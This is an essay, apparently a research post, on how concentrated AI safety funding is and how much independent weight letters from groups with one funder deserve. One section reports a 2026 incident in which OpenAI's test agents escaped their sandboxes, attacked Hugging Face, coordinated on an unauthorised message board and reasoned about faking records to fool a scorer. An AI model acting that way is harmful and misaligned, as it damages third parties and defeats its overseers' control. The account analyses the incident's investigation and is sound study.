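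Many employees must also wait until spring 2027 to donate most of their stock, so giving shares away instead of selling them first does not avoid the delay. One of the largest planned releases, of up to 3 billion shares, is due no later than 180 days after the prospectus, or about mid-May, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. Staff who want to give sooner may have cash from selling shares in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth.

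When the shares become available, some donors will probably put them into donor-advised funds, which give the donor an immediate tax deduction but allow the money to reach charities later. A group that loses a Coefficient Giving grant in early 2027 should not count on Anthropic's wealth to replace it.

### Who would choose the recipients

A small part of this wealth could transform the field. Suppose AI safety groups received 1% of the $156 billion, or $1.56 billion, in one year on top of the 2026 forecasts. Nobody has promised that sum, but it would bring the total to $3.34 billion. How much the concentration of funding changed would depend entirely on who made the grants.

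| Who decides on the extra $1.56 billion | Effective number of funders |
|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving's staff | 1.65 |
| One separate decision-maker, such as Anthropic | 3.07 |
| Thousands of donors, each acting alone | 9.3 |

If the donors all followed Coefficient Giving's advice, the judgement behind the grants would be more concentrated than in the 2026 forecasts, even though thousands more people were giving. The actual level of concentration will probably be somewhere in the middle. Transformer expects donors from Anthropic to use advisers such as Coefficient Giving, Longview and the Astralis Foundation. An engineer with a demanding job and several million dollars to give has little time to interview applicants.

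Anthropic's staff also have social ties to effective altruism. Nearly 30 employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI developers combined. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Many of the staff probably know the same people and have read the same arguments as Coefficient Giving's staff, though this doesn't show that they would copy its grants.

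KSL reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, thinks the organisation "might grow a lot" but does not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". In 2028, an easy way to check this will be to ask new donors who advised them.

The Public Benefit Fund will have a different decision-maker. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the company's filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely through a special class of share. Public shareholders will have no voice in how it is run, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Since Anthropic owns the fund, the founders will probably make the final decisions on its grants too. The fund's money would then be independent of Coefficient Giving but not of an AI company.

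### When the fortunes fall together

The OpenAI Foundation is in a similar position. Olson (2026) notes in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that it holds about 26% of OpenAI and can appoint the company's board. That stake is usually valued at $130 billion, but The New Indian Express dates the figure to OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier, so it is probably too low by now. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, leads the foundation's work on AI, which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and young people as well as the safety of AI models. A narrower definition of AI safety would therefore exclude some of the forecast $250 million.

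On paper, the foundation controls OpenAI, so it has more formal independence than Anthropic's fund. But how much it can give still depends on what OpenAI is worth.

The first days of trading in Anthropic's shares showed how quickly such wealth can change. The shares closed at roughly $97 on 19 November, about 17% above the listing price. They closed at $88.30 the next day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and at $87.64 the following Monday. The Public Benefit Fund's holding lost about $8 billion in value in two trading days, roughly as much as Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014.

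Berger estimates that AI wealth will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. This matters most in a crisis, because if a serious accident made investors sell AI shares, evaluators could lose donations just when governments most wanted their help.

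In the 2026 forecasts, only the OpenAI Foundation's 14% is known to depend on the value of an AI company. The extra $1.56 billion from Anthropic's shares would raise the proportion to 54%. The true figures could be higher, because Longview does not say how its donors made their money.

Coefficient Giving would be hurt less than the newcomers. Forbes India put Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake at about $500 million in November 2025. The company's valuation has roughly quadrupled since February 2026, so the stake may now be worth $2 billion or more if the non-profit vehicle holding it has kept it all. A year ago the couple had about $21 billion in other assets, half of it already in Good Ventures. They own no stake in OpenAI. Losing every Anthropic share would therefore reduce the money behind Coefficient Giving by perhaps a tenth. Moskovitz's original fortune came from Facebook, whose parent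 company also builds AI models, so a general crash could cost the couple more.

### Government money

A public programme would keep its budget if AI stocks fell, at least until the next spending review. It would also make funding less concentrated. If a government gave outside groups as much in 2026 as Britain announced for its AI taskforce in 2023, about $127 million, Coefficient Giving's forecast share would fall to 52% and the effective number of funders would rise to 3.0.

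Most of that money would not be open to the official's ten groups, though. The UK AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, employs its own researchers. Spending on their salaries funds more safety work but does not give a rejected non-profit another funder to apply to. An analyst should count only the money a government offers to outside groups.

Public and philanthropic judgement also overlap. Open Philanthropy paid for a quarter of the US National Science Foundation's safety programme. Coefficient Giving says it supported early research at Redwood on containing AI systems that try to subvert their safeguards, and that the British institute now does this work too. National institutes have also adopted tests for dangerous capabilities that Coefficient Giving helped pay for. The officials may have recognised good research. Still, a government and Coefficient Giving may both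 support a technique because of only one funder's early choice.

Governments have their own conflict of interest, because they both fund advice and receive it. One nuclear think tank that Egeland and Pelopidas heard about went bankrupt after a government withdrew its money. A group that depends on the official's department may hesitate to tell her that her testing rule is badly designed. A grant from another country's government, or from a research council that ministers do not direct, would worry her less.

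### More funders, but with a stake in the answer

The table compares the new sources on the four tests.

| Source | New money? | Separate judgement? | Safe from a fall in AI shares? | Second chance for rejected groups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donors whom Coefficient Giving advises | Yes | No | Depends on the donor | Yes, if only Good Ventures had declined |
| Longview | Mostly | It has its own staff, but overlap is unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
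| Lightcone Commons | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation | Yes | Yes | No | Possible |
| Anthropic's fund | Yes | Yes | No | Possible, but doubtful for the company's critics |
| Anthropic's staff | Yes | Depends on their advisers | No | Likely for some |
| Governments | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Only through open grants |

Money from AI companies and their staff would make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but it would also give more donors a financial interest in the policies their grantees discuss. If the testing rule cut Anthropic's share price by 10%, the Public Benefit Fund would lose about $7 billion. A donor who has pledged shares to fight malaria might object for unselfish reasons, sincerely believing that a rule that lowers the shares' value will lead to more deaths.

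This makes the nuclear think tanks a closer comparison for Anthropic than for Coefficient Giving, because Anthropic, like a weapons contractor, sells the product its grantees might examine.

Transformer quotes an EA Forum user's prediction that donors from the AI industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". The publication expects little of their money to reach groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most advanced AI, or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If so, the new donors will give second chances mainly to groups the industry finds acceptable. Other groups may then adapt. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, told The New Indian Express that they tend to "reorient their programs toward where the money is".

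People with Anthropic shares do sometimes support limits on the industry. Anthropic has donated to Public First Action, which wants AI companies to be more open about how they manage risks and opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes stronger safeguards. Anthropic argues that such policies mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. The Public Benefit Fund may not use its shares for political giving, but that rule does not bind the rest of the company. Anthropic's staff were also almost half the signatories of the 2026 letter about slowing automated AI research. But both examples concern rules that would also bind Anthropic's rivals. A better test would be whether its staff fund a group that wants a restriction on Anthropic alone, or one that has just published a damaging report about Anthropic's models.

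Evaluators face the sharpest conflict of interest. Under Anthropic's safety policy, outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Yet Karnofsky, who led work on that policy, has written that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of non-profit that might do the reviewing. An evaluator that relies on these donations may need Anthropic's share price to hold up even if it owns no shares.

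The conflicts can also involve people who receive no grant from the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to help Anthropic achieve its public mission, has announced Richard Fontaine as a new member. Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank where Coefficient Giving has supported research. If the think tank were one of the official's ten groups, its grant records would show the link to Coefficient Giving but not the one to Anthropic.

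A cap on each donor's share would not solve this problem. A group could receive $1 million from Good Ventures and $100,000 from each of ten Anthropic employees. No donor would give more than half, and the effective number of funders would be 3.6. But the ten employees hold the same stock and may worry about the same employer. If they are counted as one funder, the effective number falls to 2. A sensible cap would apply to the combined share of all donors whose wealth comes from the same company.

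Donors could reduce the conflict by selling their shares first and paying several years of a grant in advance. The group's budget would no longer depend on the share price, although the group might still want the donor to renew. Encode's rule against taking money from executives at the leading AI companies excludes the founders' billions but not employees' pledges. An evaluator would probably need a stricter rule.

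A grant from Anthropic's staff could be well worth having for a group that studies how governments should respond to job losses, especially if Coefficient Giving had turned the group down. But Coefficient Giving's money is still the safer choice for a group that tests Anthropic's models, even though it leaves the group dependent on the field's largest funder.

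## How much weight to give agreement among groups with one funder

New donors may weaken the ties between the ten groups in a few years, but the official must decide on the testing rule now. Eight of the ten depend mainly on Coefficient Giving. Their letters probably count as more than one independent opinion but fewer than eight, and a short formula shows how quickly that number can fall.

### How shared errors shrink a crowd

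Averaging several groups' estimates works because their mistakes partly cancel, as when one group guesses too high and another too low. But averaging doesn't reduce a mistake that all the groups share, such as an error from a flawed study they all relied on.

Suppose *n* groups each estimate the share of dangerous models that outside testing would catch. A group's error is the gap between its estimate and the truth. Let σ² be the variance of each group's error, and *r* the average correlation between two groups' errors. The error of the groups' average then has a variance of

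(σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The average of *k* unrelated estimates would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Correlation between errors (r) | 10 groups | 20 groups | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

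Twenty groups count as about ten independent opinions if r is 0.05, and about three if r is 0.3. Extra letters soon add little, because k can never exceed 1/r. When r is 0.3, the limit is about 3.3, so the official would learn little more from a hundred letters than from ten.

Letters from unrelated groups add much more. Suppose r is 0.3 among the eight Coefficient Giving grantees, and the other two groups' errors are unrelated to theirs and to each other's. The eight letters are worth 8/3.1, or about 2.6, independent opinions, and the other two add one each, for a total of 4.6. If the last two letters had also come from Coefficient Giving grantees, the total would be only 2.7. To get the full benefit of the two outside letters, the official should give each about three times the weight of one of the eight.

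The formula assumes that the groups are equally accurate and that each gives a numerical estimate. It is only a rough guide for letters that just support or oppose a rule. It also cannot correct for opponents who never wrote because nobody paid them to work on policy.

### Errors and opinions

Nobody has measured r for AI safety groups, so 0.05 and 0.3 are only illustrations. The letters aren't enough to estimate it, because r is the correlation between the groups' errors, not their opinions. People who read the same sound evidence tend to agree. If testing would catch 60% of dangerous models and all ten groups say about 60%, they agree because they are right, and their small errors may be unrelated. If all ten say 90% because they trusted one bad study, they agree just as closely, but their errors are almost identical.

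Disagreement does not prove that r is low, either. The leaders surveyed before the February 2026 summit gave dates for AGI ranging from 2027 to 2045, and all of those dates would be too early if AGI arrived in 2060.

To estimate r, a researcher would need each group to make many predictions that can later be checked, such as how a new model will score on a test or whether a legislature will pass a bill. The researcher could then see whether groups with the same funder err in the same direction more often than groups with different funders. That comparison matters because groups that read the same papers will share some errors regardless of who funds them.

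A shared funder makes less difference when the groups already have more in common. Suppose the correlation between groups' errors is 0.25 for pairs with a common funder and 0.20 for other pairs. Ten groups with one funder would then be worth 3.1 independent opinions to the official, and ten with separate funders would be worth 3.6, a difference of about half an opinion. If the groups' errors were otherwise unrelated, the same increase of 0.05 would reduce the value of ten groups from 10 independent opinions to 6.9.

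Some shared errors may come from what attracts people to the field. Transformer quotes researchers who compare studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly works against its developers' aims, with ape-language studies from 50 years ago. They warn that a small, overlapping group of authors writes most of the papers, and that people worried about AI may read too much into a model's behaviour. More funders would not correct that error if they all supported people with the same worry.

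### Two opposite mistakes

The shared funder is not a good reason for an official to throw the letters away, because whether testing catches dangerous models does not depend on who paid for the research. Coefficient Giving also supplies most of the field's philanthropic money, so an official who ignored everyone it supports would rely more heavily on AI companies, which have a more obvious interest in the rule.

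Signatures on a joint statement may not be independent evidence, because the signatories may share donors, mentors and data. If one group drafted the statement and nine others signed it, the nine added signatures may show only that those groups found nothing in it to object to.

An example shows how much these mistakes differ. Suppose the official starts with a 50% probability that the rule would work and thinks each group is right 60% of the time. One independent letter in favour multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Ten independent letters would multiply them by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and raise her probability to 98%. If r is 0.3, the ten letters are worth about 2.7 independent opinions. Using 2.7 as the exponent, which is only an approximation, gives odds of about 3 to 1, or 75%. Ignoring the letters would leave her at 50%.

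Those figures apply when she has only the groups' word. Evidence she can check deserves weight on its own merits, whoever paid for it. The ties should matter most for claims she has to take on trust. A single piece of research can contain both checkable evidence and claims like these.

### Redwood and the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit software flaws. Many of the agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour.

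Redwood depends heavily on Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended $10.7 million for it over 18 months, after earlier support in 2021, and Coefficient Giving has since mentioned a grant of more than $70 million over two years. According to the headline of Stan's article, Redwood "runs on a $36m grant", which may be one year of the larger grant.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls METR and Redwood "two independent research firms". Together they produced one report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist and worked on it under contract to METR. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Cotra used to work at Open Philanthropy. The three shared an office and a set of data, and two of them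 had ties to the same funder, so their report is not evidence from two independent sources.

Their findings differ in how easily anyone else could check them.

| Finding | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face until 13 July | About 17,600 recovered actions, matched with Hugging Face's own logs | Hugging Face |
| They exploited flaws in Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages | The maker's confirmation and public release notes | Anyone can read the notes |
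| About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack | Messages and about 1,300 transcripts held by OpenAI | People whom OpenAI lets in |
| Most of them wanted to learn how OpenAI's test was scored | AI analysis of 100 of those transcripts | People whom OpenAI lets in |

The attack itself is therefore well established without Redwood. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed the agents' actions from logs they had left on a rented machine. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) reports that JFrog, which makes Artifactory, confirmed the flaw. JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. Hugging Face and JFrog had published all this by 28 July, before Wijk and colleagues started work at OpenAI.

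The number of agents and their motives are harder to confirm. Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data, but they did test whether they had been given enough. They picked 15 messages about the attack and could trace only three to agents in their first 285 or so transcripts. OpenAI ran a larger check, estimated that those transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity, and supplied roughly 1,200 more, some of which overlapped with the first set. The team then traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to agents in the full set. That is good evidence against selective disclosure, though outsiders cannot repeat the test.

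The analysis of motives is weaker. The transcripts were so long that the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of them. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and that they could not rule out deliberate deception. It classified 97 of 100 agents as interested in the scoring system, but the team had no time to check those labels carefully. Another team that gave the same transcripts to the same model might repeat the model's mistakes, even if that team had a different funder.

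Other investigators agree with parts of the account but are not fully independent of it. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the METR and Redwood assessment informed its analysis. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, a commercial security company, to validate its key findings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the behaviour had appeared more than two months before the breach. OpenAI staff told Wijk and colleagues much the same thing, so both reports rely on OpenAI for this claim.

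Somewhat better support came in September, when a coalition of AI researchers said it had found evidence that OpenAI's agents were behind a separate attack in May, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*. The agents in that attack had behaved in some of the same ways. Before treating the coalition's finding as independent evidence, a careful reader would check who funds its members and where its data came from.

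### Whose influence to worry about

Coefficient Giving's main donors have a stake in OpenAI's rival Anthropic but none in OpenAI. If their money had biased the report, it would probably have been hard on OpenAI, but it praises the company's openness. It also concludes that when agents reasoned about faking their records, they were trying to fool an automated scorer and not people, which would have disappointed researchers looking for proof of a plot against humans. This doesn't prove that the funding had no effect, but the report shows no obvious sign of one.

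OpenAI had more direct influence. It chose the dates under review and could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The team agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or how training had produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit they knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting decisions.

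They disclosed these pressures unusually well. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it. OpenAI (2026) also announced the arrangement on 29 July, the day the two sides agreed terms, which would have made it awkward to drop the investigation quietly.

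OpenAI limited what readers can judge for themselves. The private version of the report had more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for having essentially none.

The report's account of how the investigation was set up covers OpenAI's terms in detail but not who funds METR or Redwood. A sentence on that would have been easy to add. Transformer is a good model because it discloses a conflict at the point where it might affect what readers are reading. When a Transformer article mentions Coefficient Giving, the same passage states that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder. Transformer does the same for smaller donors, including Jeff Kaufman, who gave to its publisher and whose views one article describes.

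Even so, naming a funder does not show how much the recipient depends on it. A fuller disclosure would include the funder's share of the budget, when the grant ends, and whether the funder saw a draft. No disclosure can show that an author avoided a topic, as the nuclear analysts described doing.

### Funding as a political charge

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in Washington through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places and funds technology specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics argued that this network was drawing attention to speculative catastrophes and away from existing harms such as discrimination. They also worried that rules such as licences for advanced models would protect the leading AI companies from competition. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied that the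 fellowship promoted a single policy agenda, and Horizon describes its purpose as bringing technical expertise into government.

Scientific societies have paid for fellows in Congress for decades, so outside money for advisers was not new. But the critics had identified a real problem for anyone in the official's position. If a Horizon fellow summarised the ten letters for her, the fellow and the letter writers could depend on the same donor.

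The funding alone does not show that fellows changed any policy. Politicians choose whether to take a fellow, and those who do may already worry about AI. A researcher could compare the bills and questions from offices that hosted a fellow with those from offices that wanted one but did not get one. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, later accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", Transformer reports. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Anthropic stake makes the charge somewhat plausible, even though a non-profit vehicle now holds the stake. But a funder might also reject a protest group because it doubts that protests work. Checking whether Coefficient Giving has treated campaigns aimed mainly at OpenAI any differently would help distinguish the two explanations.

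Elmore and the critics of Horizon want nearly opposite policies, but both suspect that the funding helps leading AI companies. Attacks from both sides do not show that a funder is neutral, because it could favour those companies and still annoy both people who want stricter rules and people who want different ones.

In February 2026 Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* reported criticism of Coefficient Giving's past grants to left-wing groups. The largest recipient it named, the Alliance for Safety and Justice, received $11.75 million between 2016 and 2018. A spokesperson said the grants had supported projects to improve public safety, reduce government spending and keep families together, and that this kind of giving stopped in 2021.

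None of those grants concerned AI, so they give the official no evidence about whether a test for dangerous models works. An opponent of the testing rule could still use them against every group that Coefficient Giving supports, much as Moskovitz has been blamed for his grantees.

### A checklist for joint statements

The official can learn a good deal about a joint statement in an afternoon by asking five questions.

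1. Who funds each signatory, and how much of its budget does the largest donor provide? She should group the organisations that have the same main funder. Donors whose wealth comes from one company belong in one group too.
2. Where did the authors train and work before? A shared mentor or cohort matters more than a shared programme. She should ask the same about her own advisers.
3. Which competent people did not sign, and why? Some prominent people in AI safety dissent openly. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, "misguided". He attributes it partly to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Before relying on a statement that promotes this research, she should read his objections.
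4. What could she check without trusting the signatories? Public data or a repeat of the study by another team would both help, but she may have to ask for them. The pilot check in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* found no independent verification in ten alignment papers, though with so few papers the true proportion could be as high as 28%.
5. Does anyone outside the network agree, and did they use different evidence? A government body may not count as outside. Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation where METR began, is now head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For the testing rule, the official could ask an insurer that would have to pay for accidents, or a regulator that has run compulsory tests in another industry.
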